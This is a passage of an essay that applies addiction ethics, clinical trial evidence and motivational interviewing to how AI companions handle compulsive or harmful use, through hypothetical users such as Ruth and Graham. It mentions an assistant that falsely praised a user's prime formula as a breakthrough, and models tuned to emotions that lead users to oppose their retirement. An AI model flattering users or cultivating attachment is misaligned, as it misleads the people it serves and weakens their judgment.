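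Pickard has also argued that drug-seeking can't be both a real action and irresistible. *Addiction, Compulsion, and Agency* gives the counterexample of a man who can choose which route to take to his dealer but can't stay at home. This seems right, because control over how to get something doesn't prove that a person could go without it.

### Beliefs about the alternatives

The philosopher Edmund Henden thinks participants in this dispute focus too much on how strong the desire is. In *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, he argues that a choice is involuntary when a person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. A woman who hands her purse to a man with a gun acts involuntarily, even if the robbery turns out to be a prank. But a woman who couldn't bring herself to refuse a wonderful job still accepts it voluntarily, because she takes it for its pay and prestige.

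A heroin user invited to join a trial can accept, keep buying on the street or abstain. Even if craving rules out abstaining, she may freely prefer the trial to buying on the street. Henden worries about despair, because years of severe addiction can convince a person that she has no other options. He therefore agrees with Charland that researchers shouldn't simply presume that she can consent. By this reasoning, an assistant should be more concerned if Ruth says "I've got nobody else to talk to" than if she says "I really want another one".

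In *An ethical defense of safer supply*, Krieger (2026) argues that both Charland and his critics misdescribe addiction. People with addictions do have stable values. A man may keep injecting xylazine, a sedative that causes severe wounds, and still seek treatment because he wants to keep his leg. But his cravings are stronger, longer and more frequent than ordinary appetites, and his control over them is unreliable. Krieger concludes that addiction impairs the choice between using and not using, but not the choice between comparable sources of the drug. Someone offered a small bag of strong heroin or a large bag of weak heroin, with the same total dose, isn't compelled to choose one over the other.

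This distinction is useful for an assistant. Ruth's craving casts doubt on her choice to keep chatting, but gives little reason to doubt her choice of a short story over a long one, or a calm one over a thriller.

### What the evidence on control shows

In laboratory studies, researchers have offered regular users of cocaine and other drugs a choice between a dose and money. Participants often take the money, and do so more often as the sum grows. If their desire for the drug were irresistible, the sum shouldn't matter. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* accepts that this sensitivity to incentives refutes the strong claim that nothing can compete with the drug, but defends a weaker version of the disease view.

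The laboratory evidence is less helpful on whether people can stop. Someone who chooses money over cocaine in a study may buy cocaine with it later that day. Charland raises a similar doubt about reports that heroin users turned down free heroin at clinics, since the users may have preferred to wait for better street heroin. He also points out that such studies admit only people researchers have already judged able to consent, so they can't show how common incapacity is.

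Rewarding abstinence is a harder test, because patients have to abstain for weeks in their ordinary lives. In programmes called contingency management, clinics give patients vouchers, prizes or cash for drug-free urine samples. Patients tend to stay abstinent longer than with the same treatment alone, though the benefit often shrinks after the rewards end. Evidently, many people with serious addictions can abstain when doing so brings a prompt, tangible reward. But a patient who already wanted to quit for her children's sake, and managed it only when offered vouchers, did have trouble controlling her use. The results weaken the claim that addiction removes control and fit Levy's view that control comes and goes with circumstances.

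Recovery without treatment also suggests that people with addictions keep some capacity to choose. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) introduces research by Gene Heyman, which found that a choice model predicts recovery better than a compulsion model. Charland answers that a man who quits at thirty-five may still have faced urges he couldn't resist at twenty-five, and that some people die before they get the chance to quit.

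Even defenders of the brain-disease view of addiction no longer say that people lose all control. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* describes a person's capacities for choice as impaired but not annihilated. The remaining dispute, which no experiment can settle, is how hard it must be to choose otherwise before a choice no longer counts as consent.

English courts have had to decide whether people can consent to what they crave. Under the Mental Capacity Act, people lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. *Problems of Control* (Craigie and Davies, 2018) discusses Ms X, a young woman with severe anorexia and alcohol dependence. The court found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her anorexia but had capacity to make decisions about alcohol, partly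 because she took account of the calories in her drinks. Craigie and Davies find this puzzling because the court took the same fear of gaining weight that had destroyed her capacity to decide about her anorexia as a sign that she could decide about alcohol.

In anorexia cases, the courts have accepted that a person can choose something and still be under a compulsion if she has severe difficulty weighing the alternatives. With alcohol, the court seems to have treated almost any choice as proof of control. Craigie and Davies suspect that moral attitudes to drinking explain the difference. Designers of AI assistants could easily make the same mistake by treating a lonely woman's nightly chats as a compulsion but a manager's inability to stop asking for sales forecasts at two in the morning as dedication.

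### Intoxication, withdrawal and craving

Charland and his critics agree that severe intoxication and withdrawal can temporarily take away capacity, and Krieger thinks clinicians should seek consent at another time. But some patients need care during such an episode. Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose within minutes, but it can bring on withdrawal. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) discusses the argument that a patient revived with naloxone may pass the usual tests of capacity yet lack real autonomy in refusing further care.

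Craving is more controversial, because it can leave a person sober, well informed and articulate. Charland thinks it might still impair capacity between doses. In one study he cites, 66% of heroin users took the drug once or twice a day, and 52% of cocaine users injected three to eight times a day. The intervals between doses can therefore be short, and an unexpected trigger can interrupt them, so a person who passes a capacity test at ten in the morning might fail it at noon. This is a reason to investigate whether craving impairs capacity, though Charland has little direct evidence that it does.

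A better-established effect concerns timing. Krieger notes that people with addictions discount later rewards more steeply than usual when the alternative is using a drug now, so they might take a small dose today over a far larger one tomorrow. Psychologists call the pattern hyperbolic discounting and often write it as

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k is how steeply the person discounts and V is what the reward seems worth now.

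Suppose another chat at midnight is worth 4 to Ruth, feeling rested at eight the next morning is worth 10, and k is 0.25 per hour. At six in the evening, the chat is six hours away and seems worth 4/2.5 = 1.6, while the rest is fourteen hours away and seems worth 10/4.5 ≈ 2.2, so she plans to go to bed. At midnight, the chat is immediate and seems worth 4, while the rest seems worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she asks for the story. If rewards lost a fixed percentage of their value each hour, her preference would never reverse.

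The numbers are invented, but they show how Ruth could understand everything at midnight and still choose differently than she would at dinner. Her midnight request is a real choice, but it gives extra weight to whatever comes soonest. Krieger suggests prescribing heroin in a way that lets this bias affect patients' decisions as little as possible, and an assistant can sometimes do something similar by adding a delay.

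### Which requests to take at face value

An assistant can rarely assess capacity. The MacArthur interview takes 15–20 minutes, and a clinician would usually also take a psychiatric history and examine the person's mental state. Ruth's assistant has only what she types, so it can't tell whether she has had three glasses of wine, and she came for a story, not an examination. Finding that she lacked capacity would also be of little use. In medicine, someone with authority can decide for a patient who lacks capacity, but an assistant has no such person to consult and no right to take on that role itself.

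So the assistant should presume that an adult has capacity, as clinicians do. It can still decline a request, just as a doctor can decline to prescribe an antibiotic that a capable patient asks for. But it shouldn't treat Ruth's words as mere symptoms. It should consider how much this request reveals about what she wants, which is a more manageable question.

Many requests are good evidence of what a person wants, even during a craving. If Ruth asks for help with her tax form at half past midnight, the assistant should help. It should also respect a choice between two kinds of story, or a request to stop. Some requests need an immediate answer because of the craving. A heroin user who asks where to get naloxone tonight is trying to stay alive, and asking about his motives would waste time.

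A request for another story is harder. One more might mean perhaps half an hour less sleep for Ruth, but that is an adult's choice to make, so on most nights the assistant can just tell the story. A question makes sense when the request conflicts with something she has said. If she typed "last one, then bed" at eleven and asks for another that same night, the assistant can ask which statement she wants it to follow. Her answer should count for more than the original request because she will have given it with both statements in mind, and asking again ten minutes later would be nagging.

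Delay suits requests that are costly or hard to undo and that would be just as useful in the morning. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to buy a year's subscription to a storytelling service, or to cancel breakfast with her sister so that she can stay up. The assistant could prepare the purchase or the message and suggest that she confirm it after she has slept. If she still wants it then, she has lost almost nothing by waiting. If she insists on doing it now, the presumption of capacity favours letting her, since the money and the plans are hers.

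These measures depend on the stakes and the timing, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether Ruth is addicted. This also protects the night-shift nurse, who can have as many stories as she likes at one in the morning and would probably welcome a pause before an expensive purchase as much as anyone.

### Minors and people in psychosis

Adults are presumed to have capacity, and in England the statutory presumption starts at sixteen. A younger child has to show that she understands the particular decision well enough. A fourteen-year-old who asks for another story on a school night may understand the facts as well as Ruth does. But she has had less time to form the stable values that some theorists consider part of capacity, and she has less experience of how her evenings go without the assistant. Her parents also have a legitimate say in her bedtime. An assistant can therefore give her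 request less weight against her sleep than it would give an adult's, while still helping her with algebra or answering a question she is afraid to ask at home.

Appreciation is the ability most at risk in psychosis. Under *Starson v. Swayze*, a leading Canadian judgment quoted in PsychDB's *Informed Consent and Capacity Assessment (BC)*, patients don't have to accept a diagnosis or call their condition an illness, but they must be able to recognize that it may be affecting them. Otherwise, they can't apply the relevant information to their own case. The court still upheld Starson's right to refuse medication, so even a serious mental disorder doesn't by itself prove that a patient lacks capacity.

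Suppose a woman believes that impostors have replaced her doctors, and she asks an assistant to write a letter ending her treatment. She may understand every word and reason carefully from the false belief. If the assistant asks whether she is sure, she will probably say yes with confidence, because the belief also shapes her answer. Waiting until morning wouldn't help much either, since a psychotic episode can last for weeks. An assistant that sees clear signs of such a belief should decline to write a letter that depends on it and encourage her to involve someone she trusts. She can still make decisions that the belief doesn't affect, such as what to cook for dinner, and the assistant can help with those.

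## Continuing, reducing or withdrawing

An assistant can take a middle course between carrying on as before and cutting a user off. For example, it can decline to write a letter ending a woman's treatment but still help her plan dinner. It has similar options with Ruth and Daniel. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

| Response | For Ruth | For Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Tell another story whenever she asks | Discuss Priya's motives as before |
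| Continue in a less compelling form | End each story at a resting point, in a plainer voice | Stop praising his insight and include ordinary explanations |
| Slow or space the contact | Pause between stories, or tell one a night | Leave each new email until the next day |
| Decline one kind of request | Start no new story after midnight, but help with anything else | Refuse to write an accusation, but help with anything else |
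| End access | Close her account | Close his account |

The order of these responses is only rough. Ruth might resent a secret change of voice more than an open refusal. The responses also suit Ruth and Daniel differently. Spacing out the contact could give Ruth her sleep back, but it wouldn't help Daniel if the assistant still agreed with him each time they talked. The assistant can also mention the problem with any of these responses, even while continuing the story.

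### Care that doesn't require stopping

Clinicians face a similar choice when a patient can't or won't give up something harmful. Many practise harm reduction, which aims to lessen the damage of a behaviour without requiring the person to stop. A syringe exchange, for example, gives people clean needles so that those who keep injecting are less likely to catch HIV.

Hawk, Coulter and colleagues (2017), in *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings*, interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff members at an HIV clinic in the United States and described six principles:

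- Humanism: staff respect patients, avoid moral judgments and try to understand what a harmful habit does for them.
- Pragmatism: nobody has perfect habits, so staff don't demand abstinence or assume that the patient wants it.
- Individualism: staff fit the help to each person's needs and strengths.
- Autonomy: staff advise, and patients decide.
- Incrementalism: any improvement counts, and setbacks are normal.
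- Accountability without termination: patients answer for their own choices, but the clinic doesn't drop them for missing a goal.

One patient at the clinic injected drugs every day. A staff member told her that if she could manage to inject daily, she could take her HIV medicine first. She did, and the virus fell to undetectable levels while she kept injecting. Similarly, an assistant that can't interest Ruth in an earlier bedtime might offer to start the story at nine.

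Another patient described verbally attacking the staff and finding the next day that everyone was trying to get him to come back. He said he wouldn't still be a patient if they hadn't. The principle applies to Ruth because closing her account would take away the help with her taxes as well as the stories, and perhaps the only place where she has mentioned how badly she sleeps.

The virus was suppressed in 87% of the clinic's patients, a good result that its leaders credited partly to harm reduction. Interviews at one clinic can't show whether they were right, and Hawk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the six principles elsewhere.

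### Heroin on prescription

Some clinics go further and prescribe the drug their patients crave. *Heroin on trial*, by Strang, Groshkova and colleagues, combined six randomized trials from Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Germany, Canada and England. Nearly all the participants were long-term heroin users whom standard treatment had failed. One group injected pharmaceutical heroin at a clinic while staff watched, and could also take methadone, a longer-acting oral opioid. The comparison group usually received methadone alone.

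| Outcome | Heroin group | Comparison group | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in treatment (four trials) | 510 of 700 | 311 of 677 | 1.37 |
| Serious adverse events probably or definitely due to the treatment drug (five trials) | 56 among 780 people | 8 among 782 people | 4.99 |
| Deaths (six trials) | 6 of 807 | 10 of 806 | 0.65, not significant |

The pooled retention ratio is lower than the ratio calculated from the raw numbers because the pooling gives the four trials nearly equal weight, including the small Swiss trial, which found no difference.

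Strang and colleagues didn't pool the results on street heroin use because the trials measured it in different ways, but every trial favoured prescribed heroin. In months four to six of the English trial, at least half of the urine tests were clear of street heroin for 66% of the heroin group, compared with 19% of the methadone group. *Oral and injectable opioid agonist treatments for people who use street opioids*, a newer analysis of 24 trials, found that heroin with methadone kept more people in treatment than methadone alone.

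The heroin treatment was less safe. About once in every 6,000 injections, a patient's breathing suddenly became dangerously weak. Staff managed every case, but only because they were in the room. EUDA's *Heroin maintenance treatment (HAT) for chronic heroin users*, a summary by the European Union's drugs agency, draws on a broader set of trials and puts the ratio for adverse events at 13.5, with a margin of error from about 2.6 to 72. The treatment therefore increases risk, though by how much is uncertain.

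Both groups went on receiving an opioid, so these trials compare two ways of continuing. Methadone, the less compelling form, had already failed to stop most of these patients from buying heroin on the street. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant becomes too dull, she could install a companion app whose maker sends notifications all night.

After the Dutch trials, patients had to give up prescribed heroin and return to methadone alone. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* reports that 94 of the 115 people (82%) who had responded to the heroin got worse rapidly. Participants in the Canadian trial had three months to move to a standard treatment such as methadone. According to *Yet they failed to do so*, a paper based on their experiences, the study offered them no further treatment or support.

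### The case against harm reduction

Critics argue that anything short of abstinence enables drug use and encourages more of it. Their case is stronger than the word "enabling" makes it sound, and some of the evidence for it comes from the heroin trials.

One weakness is the use of retention as a measure of success. People will naturally return to a clinic that gives them heroin. In the Dutch trial of injected heroin, the methadone group had a right to heroin once the trial ended. 85% of them stayed for the full year, compared with 72% of the group already receiving heroin. Staying in treatment may therefore measure how much people want the drug. A developer who cited Ruth's return visits as proof that the assistant was helping her would make the same mistake.

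Critics can also argue that a helper who softens every consequence removes the person's reasons to quit. They can take the 82% who got worse as evidence that a year of prescribed heroin left people no better able to live without it. The randomized phase of these trials lasted at most twelve months, which is short compared with a life of addiction.

The hardest objection to an assistant using harm reduction is that the approach depends on separating the damage from the behaviour. A clean needle prevents infection even though the person still injects. Ruth's chats harm her by taking up hours when she would otherwise sleep, and a safer kind of midnight chat would still keep her awake.

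Hawk and colleagues cite research against the general charge of enabling. According to reviews, syringe exchanges reduce HIV transmission and help people reach other services. Supervised injection sites increased enrolment in detoxification, and people drank less when they were given housing without having to stop drinking. Prescribed heroin wasn't irresistible either, since most of the six trials struggled to recruit. The fall in street heroin use is also a benefit that retention alone couldn't produce.

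These replies don't fully answer the objection about Ruth's sleep. Part of the harm can be separated from the stories, because a story at nine does her no harm. But an assistant that made her midnight chats more soothing without shortening them wouldn't reduce any harm. Harm reduction for Ruth has to mean less chatting after midnight, though she needn't give up the stories.

### Compulsory treatment

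Continuing has these weaknesses, but the evidence for making people stop is mixed. *The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment* (Werb, Kamarulzaman and colleagues, 2015) reviewed nine studies of people whom the authorities had forced into treatment, with 10,699 participants in all. Three studies found no significant effect on drug use compared with other groups. Two had mixed results and no comparison group, two linked compulsory treatment to more reoffending, and two found some benefit.

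One of the two favourable results looks weak. In a Dallas programme, 21% of people who completed six months of compulsory residential treatment were in prison within two years, compared with 23% of a comparison group of probationers. The programme looks effective only when those who completed it are compared with its dropouts, 30% of whom went to prison, and people who drop out probably differ from those who finish.

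The best short-term result for compulsory treatment comes from a study of 2,095 US veterans. After one year, 61% of those the justice system had ordered into treatment were abstinent, compared with 48% of volunteers who had legal troubles and 44% of other volunteers. But the ordered group had started with less severe problems. After five years, between 45% and 50% of each group was in remission.

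None of the nine studies assigned people to treatment at random, and their median quality score was 12 out of 18. The treatments ranged from counselling in Oregon to detention with forced labour in China. This evidence is too weak to show that compulsion never works, but it gives no good reason to expect lasting benefit. A lockout would be a weak kind of compulsion, because the assistant controls only itself and Ruth would still have her phone.

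### Lowering the dose

Slowing or spacing the contact resembles opioid tapering, in which a doctor gradually lowers a patient's dose of prescribed painkillers. After 2016, US doctors tapered many more patients to try to prevent overdoses.

Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, expected to find that tapering had worked. They followed 19,377 patients who had taken a stable, fairly high dose of opioids for at least a year before the taper, and compared each patient's record before the taper with their record from the second year after it began. They left out the first year because earlier research had linked it to greater danger. Overdoses rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per hundred patients per year, and emergency visits or hospital stays for a mental health crisis rose from 3.0 to 4.4. After statistical adjustment, the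 rates were 1.40 and 1.52 times as high as before the taper.

But the increase in overdoses varied with patients' final dose. Among patients who had stopped opioids completely, the overdose rate was 0.86 times the earlier rate, a difference that chance could explain. Among those who had ended up near their original dose, it was 1.93 times the earlier rate. Lowering the dose and then raising it again may be more dangerous than only lowering it. Or patients whose lives were getting worse may have been less able to complete a taper. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and comparing patients with their own past doesn't rule out that a new problem led the doctor to start the taper.

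Other studies disagree in part:

- *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* followed 199,836 people and linked tapering to a small rise in overdose or suicide, but found no significant difference between stopping abruptly and staying on a stable dose.
- In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* linked tapering to fewer overdoses among people with an opioid use disorder who weren't receiving a substitute such as methadone, and found no link in the other groups.
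- *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found fewer overdoses when doctors began the taper within three months of a patient's reaching long-term, high-dose use.

The US public health agency's opioid guideline (CDC, 2022) describes similar conflicts. It cites one study in which people who had stopped taking opioids for at least three months had about half the risk of overdose, while a fluctuating dose increased the risk. It also notes that patients' care often ended altogether after tapering, the outcome Hawk's clinic tried hardest to avoid.

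Most of these patients were taking opioids for pain, and their bodies had adapted to the drug, so the numbers don't apply to stories at bedtime. Still, a reduction is probably easier a month into a habit than after three years, which favours saying something to Ruth soon. An assistant that restricts her, relents when she complains and restricts her again days later may also do worse than one that never restricts her.

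### When a companion changes overnight

Companies have already withdrawn things that people were attached to, though usually for reasons of their own. In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, which some subscribers had been paying for. Roughly half of the app's users had designated their companion as a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Some said that the company had "lobotomized" their companion. The same paper cites Harvard Business School research that found the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change.

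That is a fivefold rise, and some of the posts mentioned suicidal thoughts. It also means that about one post in 150 concerned mental health, on a forum where upset users had more reason than others to write. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) suggests why the reaction was so strong. When a companion's behaviour changes suddenly, people may feel that it is no longer the same individual, and a loss of intimacy can feel like rejection. If so, changing to a less compelling form isn't necessarily gentler than refusing.

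Replika users called the low mood that followed an update "post-update blues", and it could last from a few hours to a couple of months. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that many tried to uninstall the app and failed. Some restored their companion's old manner by voting its replies up and down. If an assistant still adapts to ratings, a user could gradually undo a developer's attempt to make it less compelling.

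OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The company later gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though software developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, which is still 100,000 people for every hundred million users.

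Attachment was only one reason people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that 402 (27%) expressed a personal bond with the model. Other posts came from people who had built their work around it and lost it without warning, or who objected to having no choice. A company that treated all of these posts as signs of dependence would have misjudged many of its customers.

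For some users, however, the bond was real. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. On that view, the product helped create the approval behind the protest, so the protest can't settle whether the product was good for these users, though the warning doesn't show that they were wrong.

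*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who made their own substitutes before the model disappeared instead of waiting for a decision in their favour. Like the heroin users who went back to street supplies, they found another source, though a home-made chatbot is far less dangerous than street heroin.

Most of this evidence is public posts, which can't show how people who didn't post fared, or whether some slept better afterwards. The evidence supports giving people notice and time to adjust, but it can't show that withdrawal harmed most of the people who experienced it.

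### Fourteen days without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested a planned pause in a randomized experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and asked 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

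Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported, and spent about as much time working. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the pause, when people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

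The likely reason is that people asked each other for help. Some participants described getting recipes from their families or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. The benefit was greater for people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how long they used AI each day.

Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of these users, and only 3.2% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who stops using an assistant to find recipes has an obvious reason to call his mother and ask for one. But Ruth uses her assistant when everyone she knows is asleep, so if she paused, she might go to bed or lie awake alone.

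The recruitment also made the study less likely to include anyone like her. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person in a compulsive state is among the least likely to accept. Unlike the users who lost GPT-4o, those who joined had agreed to the pause and knew when it would end. Dropout also differed between groups, with 86% of the fourteen-day group completing the survey at the end of the pause, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

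The experiment is evidence that less contact with an assistant is not always a loss. But it only weakly supports imposing a break on anyone, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that giving up AI completely would be practical or desirable.

### Where the clinic stops being a guide

Ruth's assistant is supplier, substance and counsellor at once. The HIV clinic didn't sell drugs to the patient who injected every day, and although a clinic that prescribes heroin is both supplier and counsellor, the staff who advise patients are separate from the drug. If Ruth's assistant starts a warm, searching conversation about her sleep at one in the morning, that conversation is another late chat, and perhaps her most absorbing one of the week.

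The assistant's developer may earn more when the user stays, through subscriptions or advertising. A clinic that refuses to drop difficult patients uses up staff time and patience, while a developer that follows the same principle keeps a paying customer. That doesn't make the principle wrong, but a developer who appeals to harm reduction should have to show reduced harm, such as earlier finishing times. High retention shouldn't count as evidence.

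A developer can make an assistant less gripping by removing the cliffhangers and making its voice less warm, whereas a doctor can't make heroin less gripping. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the colder AI almost as helpful as the warmer one, so making an assistant less compelling need not make it much less useful. The change should be open, though, because an assistant that secretly made itself duller would be steering Ruth's preferences. The developer could also use the same controls to make it more gripping whenever revenue fell.

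The assistant also can't examine Ruth. Nurses in the heroin trials watched every injection and could restart a patient's breathing. When Ruth stops typing, the assistant can't tell whether she has fallen asleep or opened another app. Hawk's principle of fitting help to the individual depends on knowing the individual, and the assistant has only her messages to go on.

Restraint is usually less dangerous here than in medicine. A night without a story won't usually put anyone in hospital, although losing access to the assistant could endanger a person in crisis who confides only in it. But a complete ban is worse than in medicine because a general assistant does so many jobs. Closing Ruth's account is closer to barring a patient from the pharmacy than to ending one prescription.

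The clinical evidence therefore supports reducing better than either continuing or withdrawing. It gives little reason to expect forced stopping to help much, and its best case for continuing depends on supervision that an assistant can't provide.

### Putting numbers on the choice

How far to go also depends on how likely it is that the user has a problem. Suppose an assistant can do nothing, mention the late chats gently or restrict them, and that doing nothing scores 0. A mention gains 5 if the user is compulsive and costs 1 if not, since it's a small annoyance. A restriction gains 15 if the user is compulsive and costs 10 if not. All these values are invented. If p is the chance that the user is compulsive, the expected scores are:

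mention: 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

restriction: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

| Chance that the user is compulsive | Mention | Restriction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −0.86 | −9.4 | Do nothing |
| 25% | 0.5 | −3.75 | Mention |
| 47% | 1.8 | 1.8 | Equal |
| 72% | 3.3 | 8.0 | Restriction |

About 25% of flags from the hypothetical compulsive-use detector described earlier are correct. At that level, the assistant should mention the concern but not restrict the chats. Below about 17%, even a mention does more harm than good on average, so a detector for a very rare problem shouldn't prompt one. Above 40%, restricting the chats is better than doing nothing, but a mention is still better than a restriction until about 47%.

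Raising the matter with the user also gives the assistant information. If she answers that she has tried to cut down and failed, the chance rises to about 72% on the earlier figures, and a restriction is then the better option according to the table.

That last result depends heavily on the gain of 15, which looks high given the record of compulsory treatment and how easily a user can open another app. If a restriction gained only 8, it would be better only above 75%, and the mention would still be slightly better at 72%. If it gained 5, the same as the mention, it would never be better. The loss of 10 may also be too low for the widower whose late chat is the best hour of his day.

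Milder measures change the result more than better detection does. Suppose the assistant pauses for a minute before starting a new story after midnight, and the user can skip the pause. If the pause gained 8 when it was needed and lost 2 when it wasn't, it would score 0.5 at a 25% chance of being needed, the same as the mention, and more at any higher chance. A restriction that Ruth had requested might lose even less, because the assistant would be holding her to her own plan.

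## Raising the problem and keeping limits users set in advance

On those invented numbers, mentioning the late chats is worthwhile even if the chance that Ruth has a problem is only one in four. That assumes the mention would at most annoy her slightly, which depends on how the assistant words it. Counsellors who work with drinkers and drug users have a method for such conversations.

### How motivational interviewing works

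In motivational interviewing, a counselor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for change. The psychologist William Miller first described the method in the 1980s, for problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It suits people who are unsure about changing.

The counsellor starts with an open question, one that a yes or no can't answer, such as "How have your evenings been?" She then reflects, putting what she heard into her own words and often going slightly beyond what the client said. If he says he only drinks because work is unbearable, she might answer, "Drinking gets you through the week, and you don't much like needing it." A wrong guess does little harm, because he will correct it. When he mentions a problem drinking has caused or a wish to cut down, she asks what happened, why it matters to him, and what he has managed before. National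 Elf Service's *Motivational interviewing is better than doing nothing* describes how the two then discuss what might follow from changing or staying the same, and compare his goals with where he is today.

If the counsellor knows something useful, she asks the client's permission before sharing it, and afterwards asks what he makes of it. She also resists the urge to correct him, which Miller and Rollnick call the righting reflex. A man who half wants to stop drinking already has arguments for and against it. If she argues for stopping, he tends to argue against it, and he may spend the session defending his drinking.

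Cochrane's 2023 review *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* combined 93 randomized trials with a total of 22,776 participants. Most participants had one to four sessions. The table gives the effect on substance use in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and numbers in brackets could be due to chance.

| Compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
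|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | (0.12) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | (0.07) | 0.12 | (0.06) |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | (0.09) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | (0.07) | (0.05) | (0.08) | (0.03) |

These effects are small. With an effect of 0.20, a random person from the counselled group would be using less than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if counselling had no effect. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the two figures of 0.24 and low or very low confidence in the rest, partly because 69 of the trials had a high risk of bias. They also found no clear effect on people's readiness to change, which the method is supposed to increase.

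"Usual treatment" in these trials included telling people their screening results and advising them to stop, which is roughly what counsellors avoid in motivational interviewing. So the review gives little reason to think that drawing Ruth out with questions would work better than plain advice. An assistant still has reason to prefer questions, because three in four of the users that the hypothetical detector flags have no problem, and a question does a wrongly flagged night-shift nurse much less harm than a lecture on sleep.

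Evidence on chatbots that use the method is thinner. Mahmood and colleagues (2025) had 106 smokers talk with a language model that played the counsellor. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no comparison group, and greater confidence doesn't mean they quit. Smoking is also an easier subject for a chatbot than Ruth's habit, because the smokers' habit didn't involve the chatbot.

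### A conversation about late nights

Suppose Ruth opens the app at nine one evening and types, "Shattered today. Anyway, where were we?"

A poor reply would be: "You have chatted past midnight on 19 of the last 30 nights. Adults need at least seven hours of sleep, so you should stop using me by eleven." Ruth answers that she is a grown woman, that her grandmother slept five hours a night and lived to ninety, and that she wants her story. She has now argued for staying up, which she hadn't done before.

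A better reply repeats her own word: "Shattered sounds rough. How have the late nights been going?" Ruth writes that she loves the stories but slept past her stop on the train. The assistant answers, "So you'd like to keep the stories, but they're starting to leave you tired the next day." She agrees, and adds that she keeps meaning to finish by half past eleven. When it asks what usually happens then, she says the chapter always breaks off just as something is about to happen. The assistant offers to tell her how often they have finished late this month. She accepts, so it tells her it was 19 nights and asks what she makes of that.

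Ruth herself said what she was losing, what she wanted and what was getting in the way, and the assistant can remove that obstacle by ending its chapters differently. Nine in the evening is also a better time to ask than one in the morning. If she had answered the first question with "Fine, can we get on with it?", the assistant should have carried on writing.

### A conversation about a false discovery

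Graham, a retired surveyor, believes he has discovered that the formula n² + n + 41 produces only prime numbers. He has tried every whole number from 0 to 30 and got a prime each time. He thinks the formula makes bank encryption unsafe, and tomorrow he will pay a patent lawyer £4,000. On Monday the assistant called his formula a breakthrough.

A textbook reflection would be a poor reply here. If the assistant said, "It sounds as though this has given you a real sense of purpose. What would it mean to you to get recognition for it?", Graham would hear agreement and go to the lawyer. Telling him that he may be delusional and should see a doctor would also be a poor reply, because he could reject the label and would have nothing to check.

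A better reply would be: "I don't think the formula works. When n is 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so it isn't prime. You can check that on a calculator. I called this a breakthrough on Monday, and I was wrong. I hope you'll have a mathematician look at it before you pay anyone." The assistant could add that finding primes is easy, and that the encryption he has in mind relies on how hard it is to factor a very large number. If Graham replies that 40 must be a special case, the assistant can point out that 41 fails too and ask how many failures would change his mind.

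Motivational interviewing works with doubts the person already has. Ruth wanted both the stories and the sleep, so drawing her out brought up reasons to change. Graham has no such conflict, so drawing him out would produce more reasons to believe in the formula. He may also count a sympathetic paraphrase as a second opinion, since people often read neutral replies as approval. Asking permission is also riskier with Graham. Ruth can refuse to see her sleep record and lose little, but if Graham refuses to hear an objection and the assistant keeps quiet, Monday's praise goes uncorrected.

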